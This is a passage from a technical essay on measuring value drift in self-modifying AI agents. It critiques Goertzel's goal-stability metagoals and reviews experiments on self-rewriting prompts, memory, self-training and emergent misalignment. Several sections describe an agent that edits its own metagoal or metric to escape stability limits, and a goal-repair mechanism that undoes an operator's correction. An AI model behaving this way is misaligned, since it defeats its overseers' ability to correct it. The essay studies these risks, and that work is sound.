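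Suppose that each agent on the circle would most like its values to be 5 degrees further round, and scores any value system by minus its angle from that ideal. The agent with u scores its own values at −5 and the values 5 degrees ahead at 0, the highest possible score, so it approves of the first step. Each successor approves of the next step for the same reason. But the agent with u gives −10 to the values it will have after three steps, which is worse than staying where it is. After 36 steps the values are those of w, which the agent with u scores at −175.

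In the previous section, agents tolerated a chain of small changes in return for some advantage, but here each agent wants the next change. If the chain continues for another 36 steps, it returns to u. The agent has then approved 72 changes in a row as improvements, yet it is no better off by any single standard.

Approval at each step is therefore a weak safeguard, but an objection from the first agent doesn't show that the result is bad. The essay describes the model as oversimplified and unable to distinguish abolishing slavery from brainwashing. An earlier value system might object to both. To tell them apart, we need to know how the change came about or have a standard outside the scores.

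### Requiring the steps to shrink

Goertzel looks for metagoals that keep an agent's goals stable, or at least slow their evolution, while the agent rewrites itself. He doubts that locking part of the system would work, because the rest could adapt around the locked part or persuade someone to change it. He considers several metagoals, each of which allows more to change than the one before.

In the simplest case, the agent can change its goals but not the metagoal or the metric d. If G(t) stands for its goals at time t and N for the interval between comparisons, the metagoal requires

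d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N)), with c below 1.

Each change in the agent's goals must be less than c times the previous change, where c is a fixed number below 1. Taken literally, no agent could meet this condition after an interval in which its goals stayed the same, because the next change would have to be less than zero, and a distance can't be negative. It makes more sense to read the condition as requiring each change to be at most c times the previous one.

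This does limit the total movement. If c is 0.8 and the first change is 5 degrees, the later ones are at most 4, 3.2, 2.56 and so on, and all the changes together add up to at most 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25 degrees. The limit depends on c and on the first change, which the metagoal doesn't restrict. With c = 0.98 the sum would be 250 degrees, which is no limit because no two points on a circle are more than 180 degrees apart. Even 25 degrees is enough to take u past v and change its favourite outcome from a to b.

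Goertzel expects random disturbances to keep the changes from shrinking to nothing, so that they settle at a small, steady size. Total movement then has no limit. Suppose each change is 0.8 times the last, plus 0.2 degrees from new disturbances. The changes settle at 1 degree per interval. If they all go the same way, they reverse the agent's values in about 180 intervals, and if their directions are random, the agent could be anywhere on the circle after 10,000. The metagoal compares each change with the one before it and never with the original goals, so nothing returns the agent to those goals.

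The next step in his argument is more ambitious. He claims that the metagoal makes the agent's whole development F, which takes its state to its state after a longer interval, a contraction on average:

E[d(F(x), F(y))] ≤ c · d(x, y).

Here x and y are two possible starting states. If the claim holds, the contraction theorem behind the recursive distance guarantees one long-run distribution of states, which the agent approaches from any start. But shrinking steps don't bring two agents together. Suppose one agent starts at u and another at w, and both turn 5 degrees, then 4, then 3.2 and so on in the same direction. Both obey the metagoal and settle 25 degrees from where they started, still 180 degrees apart.

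A contraction would also be undesirable in an agent whose goals are worth keeping. If F multiplied distances by 0.8 at every interval, agents starting from u and w would be only about 2 degrees apart after 20 intervals, so at least one of them would have moved 89 degrees. The unique long-run distribution does not depend on the agent's original goals.

Goertzel lists seven ways in which his argument could fail. One is that a system may have several stable sets of goals, as in the example of u and w. Another is that the metric may omit something the metagoal doesn't control, so that the agent looks stable while it drifts in ways the metric doesn't measure. He describes the treatment as semi-formal and its proofs as rough sketches, and hopes that others will make them rigorous. More detailed proofs could not show that shrinking steps are enough to make agents converge, because in the example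 the steps shrink but the agents don't converge.

### Letting the metagoal change

In the next version, the agent may also revise the metagoal. A second condition, of the same form as the first, requires each change in the metagoal to be smaller than the last by the factor c. Goertzel measures the distance between two goal-metagoal pairs by adding the distance between the goals to the distance between the metagoals. He argues that if a longer interval contains k shorter ones, both distances shrink by a factor of cᵏ over it, so letting the agent revise the metagoal strengthens the argument.

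However, limiting how much the metagoal changes doesn't preserve what it requires. The formulas treat c as fixed, but c is part of the metagoal, so the agent might edit it. Suppose c starts at 0.8 and the agent raises it by 0.1, then 0.08, then 0.064, with each edit 0.8 times the last. The values of c are then 0.9, 0.98 and 1.044. After the third edit c is above 1, so the metagoal allows changes in the goals to grow, even though the edits to c have shrunk as required. The agent would need a further rule that c must stay below 1, and that rule would have to be exempt from editing.

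### Letting the metric change

A more intelligent agent may find better ways to judge how similar two goals are, so in his third version Goertzel lets it revise the metric as well. Let d(t) be the metric the agent uses at time t, and MG(t) its metagoal. The conditions are

- d(t)(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(t)(G(t), G(t−N));
- d(t)(MG(t+N), MG(t)) < c · d(t)(MG(t), MG(t−N));
- d(t)(d(t+N), d(t)) < c · d(t)(d(t), d(t−N)).

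In the last line, the metric measures its own distance from its successor. This makes sense if the metric is a program that compares programs, since it can then take itself as input.

Goertzel analyses this case with a fixed "super-metric" D, which measures the distance between triples of goals, metagoal and metric. The agent itself never uses D. He argues that the three conditions, restated in terms of D, make successive triples approach a limit where the goals, metagoal and metric all stop changing. But he doesn't show that the conditions can always be restated this way, and he acknowledges that the argument could fail if the metric doesn't settle quickly enough.

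A simple agent on the circle meets the conditions without ever settling. It starts at u and turns 5 degrees at every step, always in the same direction. After each step it adopts a metric in which each degree ahead of its current values counts as 0.75 degrees and each degree behind them counts in full. In this metric, the next step is 3.75 degrees long and the last one was 5, a ratio of 0.75, so the agent satisfies the first condition with c = 0.8 at every step. Its steps never shrink when measured by the ordinary angle, and after 36 of them it holds w.

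The metrics also satisfy their own condition. Two metrics of this kind differ only in the point on the circle where "ahead" begins, so we can use the distance between those points as the distance between the metrics. Successive metrics are then 3.75 and 5 degrees apart, just like successive goals. The metagoal never changes, which is allowed if we read the conditions as "at most". After 72 steps the agent is back at u with its first metric, and the cycle repeats. A repeating cycle doesn't approach a limit under any metric, so no choice of D can make the argument work here.

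The argument can be repaired if the metric stays close enough to the original. Suppose every later metric gives distances between α and β times the original ones. Measured by the original metric, each step is then at most cβ/α times the last, and the total movement is bounded if this factor is below 1. In the example, α is 0.75 and β is 1, so c = 0.8 gives a factor of 1.07 and no bound. With c = 0.7 the factor is 0.93, and after a first step of 5 degrees the total movement is at most 75 degrees. If the metric had never changed, the same c would have limited it to about 17 degrees. An overseer who wants such a guarantee has to keep a copy of the original metric where the agent can't edit it.

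### Capping the pace of change

Goertzel also considers agents whose goals are supposed to evolve, but not too fast. One of his metagoals concerns the largest variation in goals that the agent considers plausible over an interval. The difference between this number and a target must shrink by the factor c at each step.

As written, this rule also makes a steady agent less steady. If the target is 5 degrees and the agent's plausible variation is 1 degree, the difference is 4 degrees. With c = 0.8, the difference must fall to 3.2 degrees or less, so the plausible variation has to rise to at least 1.8 degrees. A one-sided rule that only forbids variation above the target would avoid this and better fit his stated aim of goals that either stay steady or evolve gradually.

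His other version does have a one-sided cap, d(G(t+N), G(t)) ≤ k, with separate caps k₁ and k₂ on changes in the metagoal and the metric. The previous section showed that a cap of this kind lets an agent with u reach w in 36 steps of 5 degrees. If the metric changes too, the agent can get there sooner. Suppose each new metric shrinks every distance to 90% of its value under the last one. Steps that each measure 5 degrees under the current metric are then 5, 5.6, 6.2, 6.9 degrees and so on by the original angle, and the agent reaches w on the 16th step. A uniform change of scale like this matters with a fixed cap, but it would cancel in the conditions with shrinking steps, because they measure both steps with the same metric.

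For the capped version, Goertzel uses Schauder's theorem instead of contraction. The theorem says that a continuous map from a compact, convex set to itself has at least one fixed point, which the map leaves unchanged. Here the points are probability distributions over the agent's states. Compactness roughly means that a finite number of template states come close to everything the agent might become, and convexity means that a mixture of two possible distributions is also possible. For continuity, he needs probabilities to change smoothly even when the agent changes abruptly.

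The theorem shows that a distribution with this property exists, but not that the agent will approach it or that its goals will be stable if it does. For example, a rule might turn every agent on the circle by 5 degrees per interval. The rule is continuous, and the distributions on a circle form a compact, convex set, so the theorem applies. The distribution that spreads agents evenly around the circle stays the same between intervals, yet every agent in it repeatedly reverses its values. An agent that starts at u never approaches this distribution, because it is always at a single point.

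Any convergence must come from another part of the metagoal, which requires the agent to search for self-modifications that satisfy it. Goertzel compares this search to algorithms that find approximate fixed points by dividing a space into cells and refining the most promising ones. The search takes a lot of computation, so he expects it to suit agents with enough computing power to simulate many variants of themselves. He also argues that these agents would have a reason to stay simple enough for their own searches to work, and so to understand themselves.

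*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) describes MetaMo, a related framework in which an agent has two permanent "overgoals". One favours continuity and avoiding destabilising change, and the other favours growth and openness to revision. MetaMo comes with a stability guarantee for the combined update of the agent's goals and modulators. Such a guarantee still depends on how one measures a change in the combined state.

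### Goals that refer to themselves

In 2020 Goertzel considered an agent whose goal includes improving that goal. The agent's goal G is to achieve some aim A, create an improved goal G₁ in the spirit of G, and fulfil G₁. G₁ contains the same instruction, so it leads to G₂, then G₃ and so on, each more complex than the one before. Goertzel asked whether the series approaches a limit, so that late goals differ very little from their successors.

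The limit would be a goal that contains itself. Ordinary set theory forbids a set that is a member of itself, but a variant with the anti-foundation axiom allows it. An endless list of 1s is a simpler example, since adding another 1 at the front gives the same list.

To say that the series approaches this limit, he needed a distance between self-containing sets. His construction has four steps:

1. Draw each set as a directed graph, with arrows from a set to its members.
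2. Label the arrows with probabilities and shrinking factors, which turns the graph into a recipe for a fractal.
3. Compare the two fractals at every level of detail by their normalised information distance, which is small if a short program can turn either picture into the other, and keep the largest result.
4. Average over all ways of labelling the arrows.

The distance depends on a reference computer, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. The same computer can also supply the weights for the average in the last step. Switching to another general-purpose computer changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits. A difference of 100 bits hardly matters for goals that take a million bits to describe, but it could decide the result for goals that take 200. If an agent used its own programming language as the reference, it would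 also change the distance whenever it redesigned the language. No general procedure can compute the length of a shortest program, so in practice one must also choose a compression method to approximate the distance.

Goertzel called his conclusion tentative. He thought that a very advanced agent, late in such a series, might barely change its goals, but he saw no reason to expect this of an agent that starts with human-like goals. The early goals in a series can be very different even if the later ones are almost the same. Neighbouring goals can also become almost identical without the series settling. If the nth change is 5/√n degrees, the changes shrink towards zero, but their sum passes 180 degrees after about 350 steps.

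### Goals that grow back

In *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), Goertzel focuses on an agent's ability to recover from a change rather than the size of the change. He distinguishes a goal that an agent only stores, for example as a sentence in a prompt, from one that it "possesses". If someone deletes the stored sentence of a possessed goal, the agent's ordinary processes rebuild a goal that works in roughly the same way and has real control over behaviour. In his example, a person's honesty is also present in their habits, memories and relationships, and could regrow from them.

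He describes the state of a goal with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as a system returns to its resting state. It is zero when the agent holds the goal securely. The agent possesses the goal if its normal operation keeps lowering this quantity and damage raises it only in proportion to the damage. He reports a theorem that possession is equivalent to the existence of such a function, and that the expected recovery time can serve as one. The distance from a damaged goal to the intact one is then the expected time to recover.

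The central result concerns an agent that undergoes damage, deliberate modification and repair over and over. If repair turns the dial down by more than the next round of changes turns it up, total drift stays below a fixed ceiling forever. The simplest case has a single number x for the deviation from the original goal. Suppose that repair keeps 0.7 of the deviation in each round, and that new changes then add 3:

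xₙ₊₁ = 0.7xₙ + 3.

An agent that starts at zero has deviations of 3, 5.1, 6.57 and 7.6 after the first four rounds, and 9.7 after ten. Its deviation never exceeds 10, because at that point repair removes exactly the 3 that the changes add. The deviation of an agent that starts at 20 falls towards 10. If the units are degrees and the original goal is u, an agent that starts at u stays within 10 degrees of it even if the changes all go the same way and never stop.

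The metagoal with shrinking steps can't limit the deviation in this way, because it contains no pull towards u, so disturbances of constant size can eventually move the agent any distance from u. A pull towards a fixed goal keeps the deviation bounded as long as the disturbances are bounded. If 3 is only the average size of the new changes, then 10 limits only the average deviation, and a rare large change can still push the deviation above 10.

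Goertzel uses the result to explain why an agent needs both a "gate", which checks deliberate modifications, and a "weave", the web of memories and connections from which a goal can regrow. Without the weave there is no repair, and the deviation in the example grows by 3 every round without limit. The gate is needed because a single approved modification may otherwise be large enough to destroy the goal and everything it could regrow from.

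The gate's decision depends on the agent's current condition. To keep the deviation below 10, it can accept a change of 7 when the dial reads 2 but must refuse the same change when the dial reads 5. More time for repair also allows larger changes. After three rounds of repair between modifications, 0.34 of the deviation remains, so each modification can add up to 6.6 without exceeding the ceiling.

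Part of the technical work concerns Hyperon, the AI platform Goertzel's group is building. Each core value would have its own region in the system's knowledge graph, with rules that rebuild missing parts from surviving ones, and the dial would count the parts that are missing or disconnected. If a value can be repaired in more than one way, developers would check that every way restores the same value, since different results would show that the system never had one definite value. A modification that reorganises the knowledge graph would have to include a map from the old structure to the new one, much like the translation needed when an agent's concepts change.

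### When a correction looks like damage

A reader's comment on Goertzel's post points out that the dial registers any movement away from the current goal, whether damage or justified revision. An agent that holds a goal firmly could therefore undo a correction. In the recursion above, suppose an operator finds a fault in u and moves the agent 60 degrees away from u. If nothing else changes, ten rounds of repair bring the agent back to within 2 degrees of u. The gate doesn't prevent this, because it compares the size of a change with the capacity for repair, regardless of whether the change is an improvement.

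To make a correction last, someone has to change the goal that repair aims at, and the dial then measures distance from the new goal. This brings back the original problem. If the agent can move the reference point, it can set the dial to zero after any change. If only people can move it, the guarantee depends on protecting that access, and Goertzel was sceptical of this sort of locked component in his 2024 paper.

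Another comment concerns agents with several values, where repairing one may damage others. Suppose each round of repair keeps 0.7 of each of two deviations but also adds 0.4 of each to the other. Two deviations of 10 would each become 7 + 4 = 11 and keep growing by 10% per round, although either repair process would work on its own. A ceiling for an agent with many values therefore requires a condition on all of them together, not just a separate dial for each.

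### Proofs and tests

The recursion's ceiling on deviation follows from elementary algebra. If repair leaves at most a share r of the deviation, with r below 1, and each round adds at most s, then a deviation that starts below s/(1 − r) never rises above it. The harder claims, including the equivalence between possession and the dial, come from a technical paper that Goertzel developed in dialogue with the language model Claude and his own software agents. The paper has the same main title as the post, which presents the results without equations or proofs.

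None of this shows that a real system repairs its goals at a steady rate. Goertzel proposes to test whether one does by copying an agent into a sandbox, damaging the copy in controlled ways and plotting recovery time against damage. This would give each value a number, its "regenerative depth", which should also predict recovery from kinds of damage not used in the original measurements. He believes that his OmegaClaw agents, which combine language models with a knowledge graph, already have goals in this sense. But he says that the theory is finished while the experiments are still to come, and that testing one value in one agent would give the first measured depth.

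In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, a follow-up from August 2026, Goertzel reports that his team did not yet have the wider battery of cognitive tests it plans to use to accept or reject changes to these agents. Any such test would have to remeasure the repair rate after each self-modification, because the agent may alter the repair process too. If the share of the deviation that survives repair rises from 0.7 to 0.97, the ceiling rises from 10 to 100.

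## What experiments on self-modifying language models have measured

Researchers have tracked language models that rewrite their own instructions, accumulate memories or train on their own answers. They have measured change in ways ranging from the overlap of words in two prompts to scores in a programming contest. Most of these methods don't measure values, and some of the experiments lack the control needed to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation.

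### Values as words in a prompt

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tried it out in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted it, rejected it or declared that it had finished. Stroganov asked the model to improve itself in a third of the runs, asked it to make itself happier in another third, and set no goal in the rest. Each combination of model and instruction had three runs, for a total of 54, nearly all limited to 20 versions.

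To compare the final prompts, Stroganov sorted value words into 14 families, one of which includes "honest", "truth" and "sincere". The overlap of two prompts is the number of families that both mention, divided by the number that at least one mentions. It averaged 0.59 for two prompts by the same model and 0.48 for two prompts by different models. When Stroganov shuffled the models' names among the prompts 5,000 times, the same-model average was only about 0.49, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

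One minus the overlap measures the distance between two prompts as the share of their combined values that only one of them mentions. Two runs of the same model end up 0.41 apart on average, and two runs of different models 0.52 apart. Both figures include the spread among a model's own runs, which comes partly from the three different instructions. Subtracting that spread, as energy distance does, leaves an average of 0.11 between models. The spread varied a lot between models, with an average overlap of 0.77 among GPT-5.1's final prompts and only 0.28 among Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

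Stroganov also asked five of the unmodified models about their values in neutral terms. Each model's final prompts overlapped more with its own answers than with the other models' answers, by margins of 0.03 for Grok-4 to 0.17 for GPT-4o. This suggests that the final prompts mostly contained values already present in the unmodified models' answers. The margins are small partly because a typical set of answers mentioned 11 to 13 of the 14 families, which left little room for differences.

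In 22 of the 54 runs, a revised prompt dropped at least one of four core families (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) that the previous version had mentioned. But a model can keep a value after removing the words for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The new version had no words for helpfulness or uncertainty, but the model's own tests showed no loss of ability compared with the previous 50-word version.

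A word family can also match a prompt that doesn't express the value. The search matches parts of words, so it counts a Grok-4 prompt about "resilient harmony" as mentioning safety, because "harmony" contains "harm". It would also count "Never be honest" as mentioning honesty. Stroganov therefore had a language model classify the values in each run's first and last prompts by meaning. By that measure, clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model. GPT-4o rarely used "honest" or "truth", but wrote about being accurate and transparent.

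### When the wording changes and the answers do not

Stroganov's only test of behaviour was a blind audit of the runs in which models were asked for improvements. The audit covered five models and a sample of the changes they had adopted. Each model answered the same question under its old prompt and its new one. Then, under the old prompt, it judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced each. It saw each pair in both orders, and if its verdict depended on the order, Stroganov counted the answers as indistinguishable.

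| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's runs to 101 versions, and the model never declared that it had finished. Successive prompts typically shared only about half of their combined vocabulary, yet the judge could not reliably tell any of the 20 pairs of answers apart. A word-based distance would therefore give a very long path for a model whose answers did not detectably improve or decline.

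The audit compares the quality of answers, not the values behind them. Two pieces of advice can be equally good even if one favours privacy and the other convenience. Each model also judged its own answers, so the audit would have missed any change that the model could not detect.

The models differed more clearly in their self-modification rules than in their value words. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 72% of its drafts and stopped in every run, usually within three versions. GPT-4o rejected 4% and stopped in one of nine runs. The distance between two final prompts doesn't measure this difference, which affects what the models would do next.

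### Undoing a modification

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether undoing a modification also undoes its effects. In the first experiment, Tallam gave GPT-4.1 mini a self-description with instructions to advise carefully and be open about uncertainty, then replaced it with one that had instructions to give quick, decisive advice. The model next handled a series of user requests for speed and few caveats, and it could store these requests in a lasting memory. Tallam then restored the original self-description but left the memory in place.

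A second model, GPT-4.1, rated the answers to five ambiguous business problems on scales from 1 to 7. Tallam reports that 68% of the shift towards the decisive style survived. The same calculation for the other ratings gives between 65% and 94%, depending on the trait.

| Rating | Original | Edited, with memory | Restored, memory kept | Share of shift remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive style | 2.0 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 68% |
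| Preference for immediate action | 3.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 65% |
| Thoroughness | 7.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 94% |
| Awareness of uncertainty | 7.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 94% |

The experiment doesn't show that the edited description caused the effect that remained. The memory held requests from users who wanted fast answers, and the model may simply have been following them. Tallam didn't test the model with the same requests under its original description. If it had also scored 5.4 then, the edit would have had no lasting effect on the score.

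The 68% rating has two further problems. The edited model scored 7.0 for decisive style, the top of the scale, both with and without the memory. The real shift may have been larger than 5 points, in which case a smaller share of it survived. The judge also received the self-description active for each answer, so it was not blind to the condition.

### A control that cannot vary

The May 2026 version of Tallam's paper also reports a pilot study with two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The pilot study replaces the judge's ratings with two distances between texts. Edit distance is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one answer into the other, divided by the length of the longer answer. Embedding distance is one minus the cosine between the two lists of numbers that represent the answers' meanings. The share of the shift that remained was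 92% and 95% by edit distance, and 78% and 80% by embedding distance.

These figures do not update the 68% from the first experiment, and Tallam warns against comparing the two directly. The new figures measure changes in text instead of a trait, and the pilot also used different descriptions, tasks and memories.

The control distance in the pilot is zero because Tallam compares each control answer with itself. Two answers from an unmodified model to the same prompt would normally differ in wording, and so would its answers to two prompts with the same meaning. Without an estimate of this variation, we can't tell how much of the measured distance comes from the modification.

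For GPT-4o mini, the average embedding distance from the control was 0.196 after the edit with memory and 0.149 after the restoration, so 76% of the distance remained (averaging the ratios for individual answers gives the reported 78%). Tallam's formula subtracts the control's distance from both figures, which changes nothing when that distance is zero. If harmless variation accounted for 0.10 of each figure, the share remaining would be 51%, and if it accounted for 0.14, 16%. The pilot produced three control answers per task for each model, so comparing them would give a first estimate of this variation.

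Another problem with edit distance is that it depends on length. GPT-4o mini's control answers averaged 1,580 characters, and its answers after the restoration averaged 575. Turning a 575-character text into a 1,580-character one takes at least 1,005 insertions, so the difference in length alone produces a distance of 0.64. The measured distance was 0.76. Tallam therefore treats the edit distances only as supporting evidence.

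A more basic problem is that the pilot's memory did not depend on the edit. To avoid steering the model, Tallam used a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers that the model did not write and that were unrelated to the tasks. After the restoration, the model reads only these items and its original description, so the remaining distance must come from the items or from ordinary variation. The pilot therefore measures the effect of adding text to the model's context.

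Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate the effect of memory from a general sensitivity to context, and plans a study of 2,700 answers with more conditions. One condition restores the description and clears the memory. Tallam notes that its distance will again be zero or close to it, because the model receives the same input as in the control. Another condition fills the context with irrelevant text of the same length, which gives a better estimate of harmless variation. To detect a trace of the edit, the study would also need memories that the model formed under each description.

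### Training on selected answers

*Value Dynamics*, a forum post about a five-week project, reports experiments that changed the models' weights instead of their prompts. The project first trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge chose two, and the model trained on those two. The project then measured the value again on separate prompts. For gambles, the value is the share of answers that pick the risky option, so the distance between two models is the difference between their shares.

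The post forecasts the change in each round from two quantities:

- Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six answers to a prompt.
- Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value.

The product of the agreement and the spread predicts how much higher the value will be among the chosen answers than among all six. If the judge rates an answer one standard deviation above average, the answer's value is expected to be above average by this product. For normally distributed ratings, the best two of six average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close enough to 1 that the forecast omits this factor. The forecast then assumes that training moves the model to the average of the chosen answers.

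Suppose three of the six answers to each prompt choose the risky gamble, so the average and the spread are both 0.5. If the agreement is 0.6, the chosen answers should average 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the model's next value should be about 0.8. If the agreement is −0.6, the next value should be about 0.2. Two models with these judges are at snapshot distance 0 now but should be 0.6 apart after one round. If all six answers are the same, the spread is zero and the judge can't change the value. In one experiment, adding answers from the original model to such a uniform pool let the judge change the value again.

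In the post, forecasts of the value at the end of a run that used only first-round measurements had an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. The forecast for a single round, based on the average of the chosen answers, had an error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change.

Assuming no change provides a baseline for the forecast but doesn't measure noise. Measuring noise would require testing the same model repeatedly without training it. The project did include limited sampling among three sources of noise in a simulation. The final values of the simulated runs had a standard deviation of 0.387, close to the 0.370 of the real runs.

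Predicting no change from the starting value gave an average error of 0.31 after one round and 0.43 after four, so much of the movement happened in the first round. That is a jump on a scale of 0.1 per round, but each round involves many small weight updates, and recording the value during a round might show a steady drift.

In one set of runs differing only in random seed, some models moved up and others down. The judge's agreement depends on the answers it judges, and training changes those answers, so small random differences in agreement grew over the rounds. A forecast that holds agreement constant must predict the same direction for every run. As with the coin agent, the average outcome would be misleading. If half the runs ended at 0.1 and half at 0.9, the average would be 0.5, even though no run ended there.

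For insecure code, the project scored a model's answers to three questions about its coding habits and did not check the code it wrote. A model could therefore become more willing to admit to writing insecure code without writing more of it, or the reverse.

### Scores as a substitute for values

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a short statement of values and let it improve a program over 15 sessions. The statements expressed four broad types of value from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. One control group received no statement, and another received irrelevant text of similar length. Each group had ten runs on each of six tasks.

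In the main experiment, the agent received the original statement at every session. In a follow-up on one task, a contest problem about drawing a polygon, the agent could rewrite the statement. The table shows the average final scores.

| Starting statement | Fixed | Revisable |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
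| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Highest minus lowest | 60,383 | 20,391 |

The range was three times as wide with fixed statements as with revisable ones. Openness fell and conservation rose, and both changes were statistically significant. These results do not establish that the agents' values converged, as other results in the same paper show.

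Agents' scores can become closer while their values stay the same. In the game 2048, the agent normally wrote the entire playing program. In a second version, it could only tune the settings of a program that Liang and colleagues supplied. The value statements were fixed in both versions, but the range of average scores across six groups of ten runs fell from 1.81 to 0.70 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a range of about 0.8. The restricted task probably left the agents too little freedom for their values to affect the score.

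Agents with similar scores can also write very different programs. On a task of finding mathematical formulas, no group scored significantly differently from the agents without values. But agents given openness as a value wrote programs averaging 2,022 lines, compared with 1,053 for agents without values.

Wording affects scores too. Liang and colleagues rewrote the openness statement as a set of rules while keeping its commitments, and the average score on the polygon problem fell by 12,268. When agents revised the statement themselves, the average fell by 14,685. The rules were longer than the original statement, so length may explain part of the first drop, but scores can clearly fall this much without a change in the underlying values.

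The revised statements were several times as long as the originals and mostly specific to the task. Agents that add similar advice about drawing polygons could score as more alike even if one still prefers bold changes and another caution. Testing the revised statements on a different task would help show whether the agents' general values had changed, but Liang and colleagues did not do this.

Comparing the programs themselves would be more informative than comparing their scores. In the main experiment, Liang and colleagues described each program by features such as its length, structure and naming, then found the five programs most similar to it on the same task. By the last session, between 23% and 38% of these neighbours came from agents with the same values, depending on the task, compared with about 15% expected by chance. Some of the similarity was due to length, but after adjusting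 for this, the share was still above chance on five of the six tasks. The same analysis of the runs with revisable statements would show whether those agents had begun to build similar programs.

### Sudden changes during training

Research on emergent misalignment provides the best-known examples of a small change in training greatly changing a model's behaviour. These studies raise the same measurement problems as self-modification, although people trained the models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, nor did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested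 for a computer security class.

Comparing a model before and after training can't show whether it changed suddenly. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, therefore examined a model during training. They trained only a very small adapter, which adds a single learned direction to the model's activations. That direction turned sharply during a short stretch of training. When they amplified the adapter's effect, the share of misaligned answers also rose sharply over a short stretch.

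The sudden change in direction is weaker evidence about values than it may appear, because this kind of adapter starts with no effect and a small step can turn a very short vector a long way. Similarly, a small change to a value system close to total indifference can move it a long way around the circle. Amplifying the adapter shows the direction's effect at greater strength, which can differ from the model's behavior at that point in training.

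The share of misaligned answers can also make a gradual change look sudden. Betley and colleagues had a language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and counted coherent answers below 30 as misaligned. Suppose the average rating falls from 90 to 10 by one point per step, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 5. The share below 30 then rises from 7% to 93% within about 15 steps. Publishing the ratings as well as the share would show that the change was gradual.

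In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) compared the whole distribution of a model's answers at different points in training, instead of relying on a single threshold. They still found a rapid transition in behaviour, but it came later than the peak in the size of the training updates had suggested. They also estimated how much of the change concerned alignment rather than other properties, such as the length of answers. This is evidence that behaviour can change quickly, but a sharp turn inside the model does not show when that change happens, and not all of the change concerns values.

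### The four tests

The table applies the four tests from the first section to the measures in the self-modification experiments.

| Measure | Equivalent values at zero | Tracks loss | Small errors, small effects | Can be estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value words (Stroganov) | No, synonyms can count as differences | Not tested | No, one word can matter a lot in a short prompt | Yes, cheaply |
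| Risky choices (*Value Dynamics*) | Yes, for the gambles tested | Only if the stakes are similar | Yes, with enough answers | Yes |
| Judge's trait ratings (Tallam) | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown, no repeated controls | Yes |
| Distance between texts (Tallam) | No, rewording counts | Not tested | Unknown, control fixed at zero | Yes, cheaply |
| Task score (Liang and colleagues) | No, rewording can change the score | Only losses in the task score | Partly, averages over ten runs reduce noise | Yes, at high cost |

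The share of risky choices is the best of these measures because it is based on what a model chooses, but it covers only one value. None of the measures has a bound on regret, so a small distance in these experiments does not guarantee that one model could safely choose for another.

### A measurement procedure

A better experiment would combine parts of these studies. The following procedure suits any agent that an experimenter can copy and restart.

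1. Before the run, choose a set of decisions that the agent will not see while it modifies itself, and keep the scoring method fixed.
2. Start several copies from the same saved state. Let some modify themselves, let others do the same work with self-modification switched off, and give a third group an irrelevant change of similar length.
3. Measure every copy repeatedly at each step. Record what it states about its values, what it chooses and what it does in open-ended tasks.
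4. Save the prompt, memory, weights and random seed at every step, along with the modifications that the agent considered and rejected.
5. Compare the distances between groups with the distances within each group.

The copies that can't modify themselves show how much of the measured distance is noise. Suppose an agent that began with u appears to have moved 12 degrees. This is weak evidence that self-modification changed its values if unmodified copies typically appear to move 10 degrees, but strong evidence if they typically appear to move 1 degree. Researchers can't rely on the models to make this check. Stroganov searched 631 notes in which models explained their changes and test results, and found none that mentioned chance as a possible explanation for a difference.

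The number of runs also matters. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so three modified runs would separate perfectly from three unmodified runs by chance one time in ten. With five runs in each group, this would happen one time in 126.

Experimenters should measure the distance between an agent's values before and after a modification separately for its statements and its choices. Suppose an agent describes its values as u both before and after a modification, but its choices fit u before and the opposite values, w, after. The distance is 0 degrees by its statements and 180 degrees by its choices. Experimenters can calculate the distance by choices from utilities fitted to forced choices, but they should check those utilities against the agent's behaviour in open-ended tasks. If another party will rely on the agent, they should also calculate that party's regret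 from the agent's actual choices.

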